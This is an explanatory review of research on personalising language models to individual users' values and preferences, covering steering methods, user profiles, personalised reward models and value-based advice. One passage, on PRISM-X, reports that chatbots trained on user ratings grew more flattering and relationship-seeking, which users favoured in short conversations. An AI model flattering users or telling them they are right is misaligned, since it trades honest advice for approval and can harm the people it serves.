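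VISTA stops asking questions when the highest expected gain among those remaining falls below a set fraction of the best first question's expected gain. Xu and colleagues chose the fraction using a separate group of respondents. In the example, if the fraction were 10%, VISTA would stop once every remaining question had an expected gain below 0.019.

On the WVS, a person's answer to one question gave 43.5% of the accuracy gain from their full set of answers, and answers to two questions gave 70.1%. VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions, with 93.5% of the gain. A standard adaptive test, like those used in exams, stopped after an average of 6.7 questions, with 31.2%. The standard test places everyone on a single scale, which suits medical knowledge better than views on religion, immigration and trust.

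Eight questions keep most of the gain from a full set of answers, but that gain is small. In the main WVS test, the full set added only 1.6 points over the average person, so a system can't learn nearly everything about someone's values from eight questions. The questions may also work so well partly because they identify a person's type, as the eight clusters did on OpinionQA. On PrimeX, VISTA stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions with only 62.5% of the gain.

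### When personalization makes predictions worse

Steering a model towards someone's values can make it less accurate about their ordinary opinions. On PrimeX, 38% of people's answers differed from the most common one. For those answers, the right person's numbers raised accuracy by 11.2 points over the average person's numbers, though only to 24.4%. For the 62% of answers that agreed with the majority, accuracy fell by 3.7 points. The net gain was therefore

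0.38 × 11.2 − 0.62 × 3.7 = 2.0 points

If these effects were the same for everyone, steering would help only people who disagreed with the majority on more than about a quarter of the questions. Someone with mostly common opinions would get better predictions from the average person's numbers. Putting a person's answers in the prompt is riskier, because it gained 15.4 points on minority answers but lost 7.8 on majority ones. On the WVS, VISTA lost only 0.3 points on majority answers, which was not statistically significant.

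One reason to steer a language model instead of using the value model alone is that a language model can write. Xu and colleagues had Llama write short opinions on PrimeX topics for 686 people, using a version of VISTA that inserts learned numbers at the start of the prompt. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged which side each text took. Using each person's own numbers instead of the average person's improved agreement with people's survey answers by only 1.2 points, and on majority opinions it lowered agreement by 2.1 points.

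VISTA's texts agreed with people's answers 2.7 to 4.3 points more often than texts from unsteered or prompted versions of Llama. Most of that lead must come from training that improves agreement for everyone, since the individual's numbers account for only 1.2 points. The steered texts also read more naturally. When Llama had the person's general beliefs in its prompt, it recited them in 77.6% of its texts, so an opinion on pensions might open with a remark about whether everything happens for a reason. VISTA did this in 0.9% of its texts.

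### Can people correct a profile?

A written profile lets a woman object to a description such as "cautious with strangers", which she couldn't do if the profile gave only the number −1.10. VISTA's numbers are partly interpretable, because the main direction in which they steer the model on the WVS corresponds roughly to religious traditionalism. But changing her position along that direction would change the predictions about her views on religion, immigration and science together, even if only one of them was wrong.

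Words are less precise than numbers, as the experiment with simulated diners shows. Xu and colleagues wrote a sentence describing each diner's true tastes, such as that someone loves spicy food and somewhat prefers vegetarian dishes. Llama, given this sentence, made worse recommendations than VISTA, which had to infer the tastes from the diner's choices. Llama matched VISTA when the sentence also gave the exact strength of each taste as a number. So a profile can be both readable and precise if it combines words with a score for each taste, at least for tastes this simple.

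A readable profile is only useful if people notice the mistakes in it. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a companion bot for about a month. A model then filled in Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire for each person from the chats. On a six-point scale, 63.6% of its ratings were within one point of the person's own, compared with between a third and a half for random guessing. When participants saw two unlabelled charts of their values, 75% preferred the one based on their own answers and 25% preferred the one based on the model's.

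Participants caught some errors. The model rated one person low on wanting to be wealthy, partly because they had mentioned a cheap kebab, which the participant found forced. Another participant rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up in the chats. After reading this explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. Yun and colleagues saw the same tendency to self-doubt in several others, although some participants had good reason to change their minds because they had misread the questionnaire.

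People's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it is accurate. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) found that people generally believed made-up predictions about their own behaviour, whether they were told the predictions came from an AI, astrology or a personality test.

Showing people the evidence for each claim in their profile may help. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, did this with profiles of how 20 office workers communicate, not of their values. Next to each score, participants could read extracts from their own messages and meetings. In 411 reviews, they agreed with the profile 141 times, rejected its score 142 times, replaced their own score with the model's 31 times and chose a score in between 42 times. The rest were unclear. Participants rejected the model's score about twice as often as they moved towards it, so they weren't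 simply deferring to the model, but the study doesn't show how often they were right.

Even an accurate correction may not change the predictions as intended. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) studied a system that predicts film ratings from written profiles. The profiles predicted ratings almost as well as a person's full reviews, with an average error of 0.78 stars compared with 0.76. But when the researchers changed a profile to favor crime thrillers instead of romantic comedies, the predicted ratings rose by similar amounts for romance, action and crime films, so the recommendations hardly changed. In Cronbach's terms, the edit raised the person's predicted ratings in general, with little effect on which films the person was predicted to prefer.

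Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training, which rewarded accurate ratings rather than the right order of films. Predictions can follow the meaning of a profile, as those of Sorensen and colleagues' decoder clearly did. But the film results show why developers should test whether edits to a profile work before inviting users to make them. Edits are more likely to fail if the system shows users a written summary but predicts from a hidden vector, because changing the summary might then do nothing.

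Some researchers try to combine the advantages of text profiles and vectors. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) trains a model to write text profiles and rewards it when a profile is useful to a vector-based recommender and helps predict the user's next choice. However, this training could encourage the private code that Sorensen and colleagues avoided by leaving their encoder untrained. A test of such a system should therefore also check that people understand the profiles correctly.

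Correcting a profile might not improve predictions much. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people used sliders to state what they wanted from an AI's answers. Adding these priorities to a model of what people in general prefer didn't detectably improve its predictions of which answers each person would rank higher. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their value profiles, but they didn't test whether this helps.

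Letting people correct their profiles can be worthwhile even when it makes predictions less accurate. Suppose a man's answers show that he cares a lot about money, and he deletes that line from his profile because he wishes he didn't. The system will probably get worse at predicting his next survey answer, but he may still prefer advice based on the edited profile. A written profile lets him make that choice. For a system that advises people, I would give up some accuracy to keep the profile readable.

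## How are preferences between chatbot answers tested person by person?

A chatbot company can easily show users two answers and ask which is better, but it seldom asks them about God or income differences. Tests of individual preferences therefore use choices between answers. The model sees some of a person's past choices and two new answers to a question, then predicts which one the person picked. Random guessing gets 50% right.

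Researchers can compare people directly in a survey because everyone answers the same questions. Chatbot users write their own questions, so hardly any two of them judge the same pair of answers. The answers in a pair also tend to differ in several ways at once. Suppose a man asks whether to move his father into a care home and picks the answer that stresses family duty. From his choice alone, researchers can't tell whether he agreed with the advice or picked that answer because it was shorter. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, call this the problem of *preference attribution*. They separate content, which includes opinions and values, from presentation, which includes length and formatting.

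### One score for everybody

A *reward model* scores an answer by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, or to choose the best of several drafts. The standard way to learn scores from choices, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people chose get high probabilities.

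Most reward models learn from everyone's pooled choices. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each compare a brief answer with a detailed one for each of ten questions. Ana and Ben always choose the brief answer, and Chloe always chooses the detailed one.

| User | Chose the brief answer | Pooled model is right | Personalised model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 |
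| Chloe | 0 of 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All three | 20 of 30 | 20 (67%) | 30 (100%) |

The pooled model learns that brief answers win two thirds of the time, so it scores them 0.69 points higher and predicts that everyone will prefer them. It is right 67% of the time on average but always wrong about Chloe, although her first few choices would have been enough to identify her taste. More data from people like these three wouldn't help, because the model gives an answer the same score no matter who reads it.

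A *personalised reward model* estimates a separate scoring function for each user from that user's past choices. The last column assumes it has learned all three tastes perfectly.

### Tests with real users

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public record of such choices. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who first described their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. Most then held six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links each rating to the profile of the person who gave it. The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words so that length would affect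 the ratings less.

PRISM suggests that people's stated priorities are a poor guide to their choices. On average, participants rated the importance of an AI being factual, fluent and helpful at 86 to 89 out of 100. They rated the importance of it matching their values at only 54 on average, and they disagreed widely about this. These stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing a reply.

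Ryan and colleagues built the PersonalRewardBench test from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only users with at least five pairs of answers, questions that GPT-4o-mini judged suitable for personalization, and pairs where five language models disagreed about which answer was better. This left 723 PRISM users and 131 of the 13,383 Arena users.

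The last filter removes pairs in which one answer is clearly better, which a pooled model could solve easily. But models may also disagree because the two answers are about equally good, and then the person's own choice might change from one day to the next. Without data on how often people make the same choices when asked again, we can't tell how high a score is possible.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. In the first three rows, the model is given the two answers and predicts which one the user would prefer. For the last two, Ryan and colleagues trained it as a reward model.

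| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographic facts | – | 53.9% |
| Written persona and examples of past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Reward model trained on pooled choices | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| The same, with written personas | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The pooled reward model did much better than the prompted model given information about the user. It also beat three earlier kinds of personalised reward model, whose best scores were 60.6% on Arena and 58.3% on PRISM. Adding personas to the reward model raised its score by less than a point, which is within the margin of error. The comparison favours the pooled model because it could train on the full, unfiltered datasets. Still, it serves the same purpose here as the majority baseline in a survey test.

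Ryan and colleagues also checked whether their personas described the right people. PRISM users had written down what they wanted from an AI, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the personas strongly matched these statements. It judged that personas written by the 70B model matched the right user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's 46% to 47% of the time, so many of the personas were probably general enough to fit other users too.

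### Using the question as the answer key

PRISM and Arena users rarely leave a long history. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) uses longer ones from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where some people have posted over a hundred questions. Each post has a short title and a longer description of what the person needs to know. LaMP-QA gives a model the title and the person's earlier posts but hides the description. Another language model extracts from the description about five points that a good answer should cover, and a third scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it covers them.

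The researchers also tried giving the model a random user's posts. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.468 with no posts, 0.471 with the asker's own posts and 0.374 with the random user's. The large gap between the last two scores comes almost entirely from the harm done by the random user's posts. The smaller Gemma 2 benefited more from the asker's posts, which raised its score from 0.327 to 0.400. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.534 with a *planner*, a model trained to predict from a person's posts which points they would want covered.

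The person who asked the question never judges these answers. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that this person would be the most reliable judge, but say that getting their opinion is usually impractical. The points also describe what someone needs to know about one problem, which may have little to do with their values.

### Inside Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) turned LaMP-QA into a test for reward models. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers of up to 100 words, with the user's ten most relevant earlier posts in its prompt. The prompt for the "preferred" answer listed the hidden points as things the user expected, while the prompt for the "rejected" answer listed them as things to avoid. A reward model is counted as right if it favours the "preferred" answer, although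 no user chose between the two.

Five annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and Gemini rewrote those they found unsatisfactory. In the final ratings, preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the user's points, and rejected answers about 1.5. Rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user, but these gaps mean a reward model could often find the preferred answer by judging general quality.

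Their own example shows how this can happen. The question is "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?", and one of the hidden points is communication with the supervisor. The preferred answer recommends talking to her openly. The rejected answer discusses the research topic and never says whether to tell her. Most readers would prefer the first answer without knowing anything about the student, because it answers the question.

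| What the model used | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style only (best simple program) | 65.0% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.1, no user history | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no user history | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no user history | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with the hidden points | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The reward models in Ma and colleagues' main comparison never saw the users' histories, so the top score of 75.9% measures how often the preferred answer looks better to a reader who knows nothing about the user. It doesn't measure how well the models use a history, though Ma and colleagues present it as evidence that reward models struggle with personalization. They left the histories out because most reward models aren't trained to use them, and adding the raw posts lowered the scores. When a planner first turned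 the posts into a list of likely points, the scores recovered and often rose above those without any history.

The scores of 98% to 99% don't show how well a model could do with a user's history alone, either. Gemini wrote the answers to include or avoid the hidden points, so a model that has the list can check which answer covers them. The points come from the description of the current question, and a student's earlier posts may give no hint that they now want to compare two research methods. The researchers could have measured the value of the history by replacing it with another user's, as in LaMP-QA, but they report no such comparison.

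Ma and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They had six reward models each choose the best of 16 drafts, then scored the chosen drafts against the users' points. The reward models' ranking on this task had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.37 when Ma and colleagues used the reward models to train a chatbot. The correlations for PersonalRewardBench were lower, at 0.03 to 0.14. With only six reward models, all these figures could easily be due to chance.

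Another approach is to study cases in which a person's choice went against the community's. These cases are useful because a model of pooled preferences would tend to get them wrong. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues used such cases to identify six factors that personalised answers should address, then built a test with 1,985 user profiles around those factors.

### What users disagree about

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (November 30, 2026) examined which features of an answer people like and how much their tastes differ. They used 128,317 comparisons from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), made in the summer of 2024 and between April and July 2025. They measured 13 features of each answer's style, such as length, tables, emoji, links and tone, and had a language model score its factual accuracy from 0 to 10.

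They then estimated how much each feature adds to an answer's appeal. Leaving out some smaller terms, the appeal of an answer to user *i* is

V_i = Σ_k b_ik·x_k + δ_m − a_i·L(s)

Here x_k is the amount of feature *k* in the answer, and b_ik is how much user *i* likes that feature. δ_m is the general appeal of the model *m* that wrote the answer. L(s) is the penalty for an accuracy score of *s* instead of 10, and a_i is how much the user cares about accuracy. The difference in appeal between two answers determines the probability of choosing each, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Users can also reject both answers.

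Fradkin and colleagues assumed that users' tastes for each style feature follow a bell curve, then found the averages and spreads that best explained all the votes. They didn't estimate each user's tastes separately.

Accuracy had the largest effect, but mainly when an answer was seriously wrong. An answer scoring 7 for accuracy beats an otherwise identical one scoring 3 about 73% of the time, while a perfect answer beats one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. Lengthening an answer by one standard deviation gives it a 60% chance of winning, so length can matter as much as accuracy when both answers are fairly accurate.

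The next table, partly calculated from their estimates, shows how likely different users are to choose an answer with a given feature over an otherwise identical one without it. The low and high columns are for people whose taste for the feature is one standard deviation below and above average.

| Feature | Low taste | Average taste | High taste | Users who prefer answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
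| Link | 17% | 49% | 81% | 52% |
| Emoji | 29% | 52% | 75% | 46% |
| Table | 35% | 54% | 72% | 42% |
| Greater length | 52% | 60% | 67% | 9% |

On average, users are almost indifferent to links, but many strongly like or dislike them. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices would learn that links hardly matter and miss both groups' preferences. There is less to gain from personalizing length, because most people agree that longer answers are better. Preferences about links also affect fewer choices than the table might suggest, because only 4% of the answers contained a link.

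Fradkin and colleagues then turned simulated users' tastes into instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as "keep the answer short" or "leave out emoji". They estimate that the intended user would prefer the resulting answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time, while the average user would prefer it 49% of the time. Nearly all of the benefit came from links, emoji, tables and length, and links alone accounted for 42%. No people judged these answers. The researchers scored them with their own formula, which gives credit for a link even if the link doesn't work.

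### A high score without any grasp of values

These results are a problem for using chatbot choices to test whether a model understands people's values, because a model that knows nothing about values could score higher than one that understands them. Suppose format decides 80 of 100 choices and values decide the other 20. A model that knows each user's taste in format perfectly, and guesses on the rest, would get about 90 right. A model that understands everyone's values but knows nothing about format would get about 60.

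The 80/20 split is invented, and we can't calculate a real one from the Arena study. None of its 13 features records whether an answer favours duty over independence, or security over freedom, so the study couldn't have detected disagreements about values. Arena questions are also mostly requests for information, writing, practical guidance and code. Values probably matter more in PRISM, where many conversations were about people's values or controversial subjects, but a PRISM score still reflects both what an answer says and how it is presented.

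To test for values, researchers would need pairs of answers that match in length, format, tone and accuracy but favour different values. They could also rewrite the same two pieces of advice in several formats and check whether the person still chooses the same advice. A limit of 50 or 100 words, as in PRISM and Personalized RewardBench, restricts length but not format or tone.

### Few choices, and simulated users

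Most people make too few choices for a model to learn much about them. Even after Ryan and colleagues excluded everyone with fewer than five pairs, the median Arena user had seven. If someone chooses the brief answer 60% of the time, there is a 29% chance that most of their seven choices will be for the detailed answer, suggesting the opposite taste. Inferring any one taste is even harder with real pairs because the answers differ in many features. The median PRISM user had 22 pairs, but they came from only about five conversations, so many of them concern the same subject.

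Fradkin and colleagues simulated how quickly a system could learn a user's tastes and use them to choose the best of ten models' answers. Ten comparisons gave 29% of the benefit of knowing the tastes exactly, and 40 gave 58%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulated users had fixed tastes and behaved as the formula assumes. Arena doesn't follow most voters over time, so the study can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in what one person wants, who might prefer a short answer on the bus and a long one at home.

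Simulated users can supply as many choices as a researcher wants, but they tend to be more consistent than people. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a model predict the choices of four types of user, one of which wanted direct, concise answers with the facts first. Its accuracy was about 79%, far above the scores for real people on PersonalRewardBench. The tests differ in other ways, but a simulated user defined by a preference for one style of answer should be easier to predict than a real person.

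*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of real and simulated users. The researchers invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked with four versions of a Llama chatbot without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers had trained a third on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a fourth on the same ratings with a set of learned numbers for each person.

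Participants preferred the two trained versions to the other two, but the individually trained version was only slightly better than the one trained on pooled ratings. This is the most direct evidence on whether learning individual preferences helps, because the people whose preferences the model had learned judged the results themselves. The small gain may partly reflect the two-year gap, during which tastes could have changed, or the small number of ratings per person. A pooled model can also adapt to users by inferring from their questions what kind of answer they want.

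The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four versions much as people had, but they predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own repeated judgments did. Compared with real participants, they also raised different subjects, resembled each other more, and were more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen.

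Training on people's ratings also made the chatbots wordier, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Participants favored this in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that it could harm them in the long run. A reward model that predicts someone's choices well may have learned that they like being told they are right. That would make it a bad guide to what they should hear about a job offer or a sick parent.

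## Can a model use a person's values when it advises them?

To advise someone using their values, a model has to identify which of those values the situation affects, weigh them roughly as the person would, and write a recommendation that makes sense. This takes more than predicting the person's survey answers, and a model can fail at any step. For example, it may correctly predict that a man cares about tradition but fail to identify tradition as relevant when he asks whether to move his father into a care home.

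Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a system that separates these steps. They designed it to give advice that ranks the competing values as the user does, not to predict what the user would choose.

### From a questionnaire to two target values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh began with 959 people from a nationally representative American sample who had completed the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire. Many of the value profiles were similar, so they grouped people by their highest value and picked eight who differed as much as possible from each of the 19 groups, for a total of 152 profiles.

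They also needed situations in which values conflict, so they had a language model write about a dozen first-person dilemmas for each of 132 pairs of values from different parts of Schwartz's circle. Other models checked that both sides of each dilemma were defensible. The final set had 1,501. In one, a person has won a six-month funded residency to produce a series about street vendors. Accepting would mean leaving three older neighbours who depend on them for medicine deliveries, and a sister whose newborn twins they feed in the evenings.

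When a user asks for advice, a language model rates how relevant each of the 19 values is to the question, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then calculates

s_v = u_v · r_v

where u_v is the importance of value *v* to the user and r_v is its relevance. Importance is the score from the user's value profile, so it is negative for values below the user's own average. The two values with the highest products become the targets. The system also picks up to two relevant values with negative importance and tells the model to give them lower priority.

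With invented scores, the calculation for the residency might look like this.

| Value | Importance | Relevance | Product | Role in the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Freedom to act | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | Target |
| Achievement | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | Target |
| Dependability | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | None |
| Caring | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | Lower priority |
| Not upsetting people | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 | Lower priority |

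Wealth is this person's highest value, but it drops out because it has no bearing on the choice. Dependability also drops out, because two values that favour leaving have higher products. This is more of a problem, since caring about being dependable is probably a large part of why this person is hesitating. The instructions therefore cover only one side of the conflict, although the model can still read about the neighbours in the question. The same happens in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's own example, where the user gave dependability moderate priority but the two targets were achievement and self-direction.

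As written, the rule also fails for someone who ranks all the relevant values below average. Those values have negative products, so an irrelevant value, whose product is 0, could become a target.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried three ways of getting a model to follow the targets. First, they named and defined the targets in the prompt. Second, they added a steering vector for each target to the model's internal activity, as VISTA does with its learned numbers. Third, they trained a small add-on to the model for each value, using about 137 pairs of answers in which only one answer expressed the value. They ran the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

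### How well the advice matched the profiles

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared these ratings with the user's profile using *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a user ranks four relevant values as freedom, achievement, dependability and caring, and the advice expresses achievement most, then freedom, dependability and caring. With *d* as the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* as the number of values, the correlation is

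ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

The researchers tested each method on every pairing of the 152 profiles with 132 dilemmas kept out of training, which gave 20,064 pieces of advice per method. GPT-4o also scored the logic of the advice from 1 to 5, where 3 means adequate and 4 means strong.

| What the system used | Match with the user's ranking | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
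| Demographic facts | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Whole value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Steering vectors | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Target values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Trained add-ons | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering vectors and prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Trained add-ons and prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity made almost no difference. In the residency example, the model recommended staying at home when it had only these facts, but recommended accepting it whenever it had information about the user's values.

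Naming only the target values worked better than giving the model the whole profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that selecting the values relevant to a question matters more than how much the model knows about the user. Another of their tests suggests a narrower explanation, that most of the advantage comes from telling the model which values should have lower priority. When they removed the lower-priority values from the targeted prompt, the match fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as with the whole profile. (The 0.363 differs slightly from the figure in the table because this test used fewer pieces of advice.) The whole profile also included the user's low priorities, but it didn't indicate which of them the dilemma involved.

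The targeted prompt also scored higher than the whole profile on Qwen3-8B (0.541 against 0.399) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.354 against 0.214). These are small models too, and a stronger one might be better at finding the relevant values in a full profile.

Values concerned with power, status, wealth and achievement were the hardest for models to express. With the targeted prompt, Gemini's advice had a match of 0.26 for users who most valued power over other people and 0.42 for those who most valued equality and justice for everyone. When Gemini had no information about the user, the figures were −0.08 and 0.15, so its ordinary advice went slightly against the first group's priorities. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models more easily express values that fit their default tendency to be caring and cautious.

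### The cost in quality, and what readers noticed

Stronger personalization generally came with weaker logic. The method that best matched users' values lowered the logic score from 4.00 to 3.41, a score Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider adequate. On Qwen, however, two methods scored below 3, the whole profile at 2.90 and steering vectors with the prompt at 2.74.

GPT-4o may have been biased against some of the values and so exaggerated how much worse the personalised advice was. When 52 people scored a sample of the advice with the same instructions, they gave ordinary advice 4.10 and the most strongly personalised advice 3.88, while GPT-4o gave 3.97 and 3.41. But the people agreed with each other so little (a weighted kappa of 0.10) that their ratings can't show how large the difference is.

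Another 51 people rated how strongly the advice expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The targeted prompt raised their ratings of the target values from 4.44 to 4.62. The increase was statistically significant, but so small that a user might not notice it. The change looks much larger in the table's correlations, which rely on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. People didn't rate the values in advice from the stronger methods, so those methods' effect on human readers is unknown. Xu and colleagues likewise found that a person's own numbers made little difference to the opinions VISTA wrote.

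The participants also did not bring their own problems and say whether the advice helped. The study shows that a model can shift the emphasis of its advice towards a profile, which is necessary for personal advice, but it does not show that the advice is better.

### Profiles inferred from conversations

A commercial assistant would probably infer users' values from past conversations instead of giving them a questionnaire. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 15 of the 20 participants (75%) preferred the value chart based on their own questionnaire answers to the one a model had inferred from a month of their chats. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 91%. The participants also had an average age of 23, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks.

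The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. After correction for chance, its agreement with people's own answers was close to zero on the stability of society (0.08) and on public image (0.07). One cause was that the model assumed people weren't interested in subjects they didn't mention.

In a system like Poole and Jahanbakhsh's, that error could lead the model to discount something the person values. Suppose a man goes to the mosque every Friday but never mentions it to his chatbot. The system might infer that he ranks tradition below average and prompt the model to give it lower priority, even when he asks about a job that would require him to work on Fridays.

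Yun and colleagues also tested whether a model could use a person's profile to write answers that the person recognised as like their own. The model answered five questions in each participant's place, including three the participant had written to vet potential friends. Participants rated the unlabelled answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

| Basis for the model's answers | Wealth and responsibility | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
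|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Nineteen value scores did nearly as well as a month of conversation, and clearly better than random values. This is encouraging because the people whose values the model used judged the answers themselves. But the ratings mix opinion with style, and some participants said they agreed with an answer but would never put it that way. Speaking as someone is also easier in one respect than advising them, because the model doesn't have to work out what would be good for them.

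### From values to choices

If values guide people's decisions, a model that knows someone's values should be able to predict what they would do in a dilemma. Kumar and Jurgens (2025) tested this in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* with a dataset called UniMoral. Speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish chose between two actions in dilemmas based on psychological tests and Reddit posts. In one dilemma, a police officer has orders to arrest his cousin, but the evidence is weak and the real culprit may still be free.

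The participants also completed questionnaires about their cultural values and six moral concerns (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity), and wrote a short description of themselves. Three small language models then predicted the participants' choices from one kind of information at a time. The table shows *weighted F1* scores, averaged over models and languages. Weighted F1 combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of the real choices it finds, and random guessing scores about 50.

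| What the model knew about the person | Score |
|---|---|
| Moral profile | 57.0 |
| Self-description | 56.8 |
| Earlier choices | 55.3 |
| Cultural values | 55.2 |

Kumar and Jurgens report that even the best of these results was not significantly different from chance. Llama-3.1-8B did better than the other two models, averaging 63.6 with self-descriptions. But the study gives no score for a model without information about the person, so Llama's result may partly reflect knowledge of what most people would do. Stronger models might make better use of the profiles.

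Any model can also learn only so much from a moral profile. An officer who puts loyalty first might protect his cousin out of loyalty to his family, or arrest him out of loyalty to the police. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that a value motivates an action only if the person believes that the action expresses it. Someone who cares about nature will be drawn to electric cars if they think the cars help the environment, and put off if they think the cars harm it.

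In one experiment, 1,724 people read about behaviours that the researchers described either neutrally, as supporting a value, or as working against it. People's beliefs about whether a behaviour served the value strongly affected how the value related to their attitudes and intentions, and could reverse the relationship. An adviser therefore needs to know what the user values and what they believe about the options.

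### Why values predict behaviour only modestly

Ponizovskiy and colleagues note that values do not strongly affect behaviour, and that many other causes affect it more directly. For example, if a value has a correlation of 0.3 with how often people do something, and both follow a bell curve, someone who rates the value above average has only about a 60% chance of doing the thing more often than average.

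*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) explains part of the gap by distinguishing a *value trait*, which is how important a value is to a person in general, from a *value state*, which is how important it is to them during a particular act. A woman who values kindness isn't kind on every occasion, because the situation has to bring the value to mind. Her general values therefore show more clearly over many occasions than in any single act. Some acts also serve opposite values for different people. One person may volunteer to help others and another to impress an employer, so a researcher can learn little about people's values from the fact that they volunteer.

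Earlier research that Skimina and colleagues review found that stimulation, tradition and hedonism were more strongly associated with behaviour than benevolence, security, achievement and conformity were. Conflicts at home often involve benevolence and security, so a profile of someone's values may be least useful for predicting some of the choices people want advice on.

A model that knew someone's values perfectly would therefore still mispredict their choices in many single dilemmas, so UniMoral's low scores are weak evidence that models misunderstand values. Similarly, models predict behavior in economic games poorly partly because people's accounts of themselves indicate little about what they do with money. A fairer test would have the model estimate probabilities for many choices by the same person.

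The gap also means good advice can differ from a good prediction. If a woman ranks her family first but works every weekend, a model should predict that she will work next weekend too. If she asks for advice, it might reasonably suggest she stay at home. A test that scored this advice against her behaviour would count it as wrong, although it may be what she wanted.

### Should assistants act on inferred values?

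Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) set out arguments for and against personalisation in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. In its favour, they point out that a few developers, often relying on feedback from fewer than 100 people, have set the standards for systems with hundreds of millions of users. For example, when asked what a wedding looks like, an earlier system prioritised Western and American customs. A personalised model could respect other cultures and beliefs and give users more control over its behaviour.

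Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results strengthen this argument because they show that an assistant that ignores users' values still gives advice that fits some users' values better than others'. Their unpersonalised model recommended one side in the residency dilemma, and Gemini's default advice fitted people who care about equality better than people who care about power.

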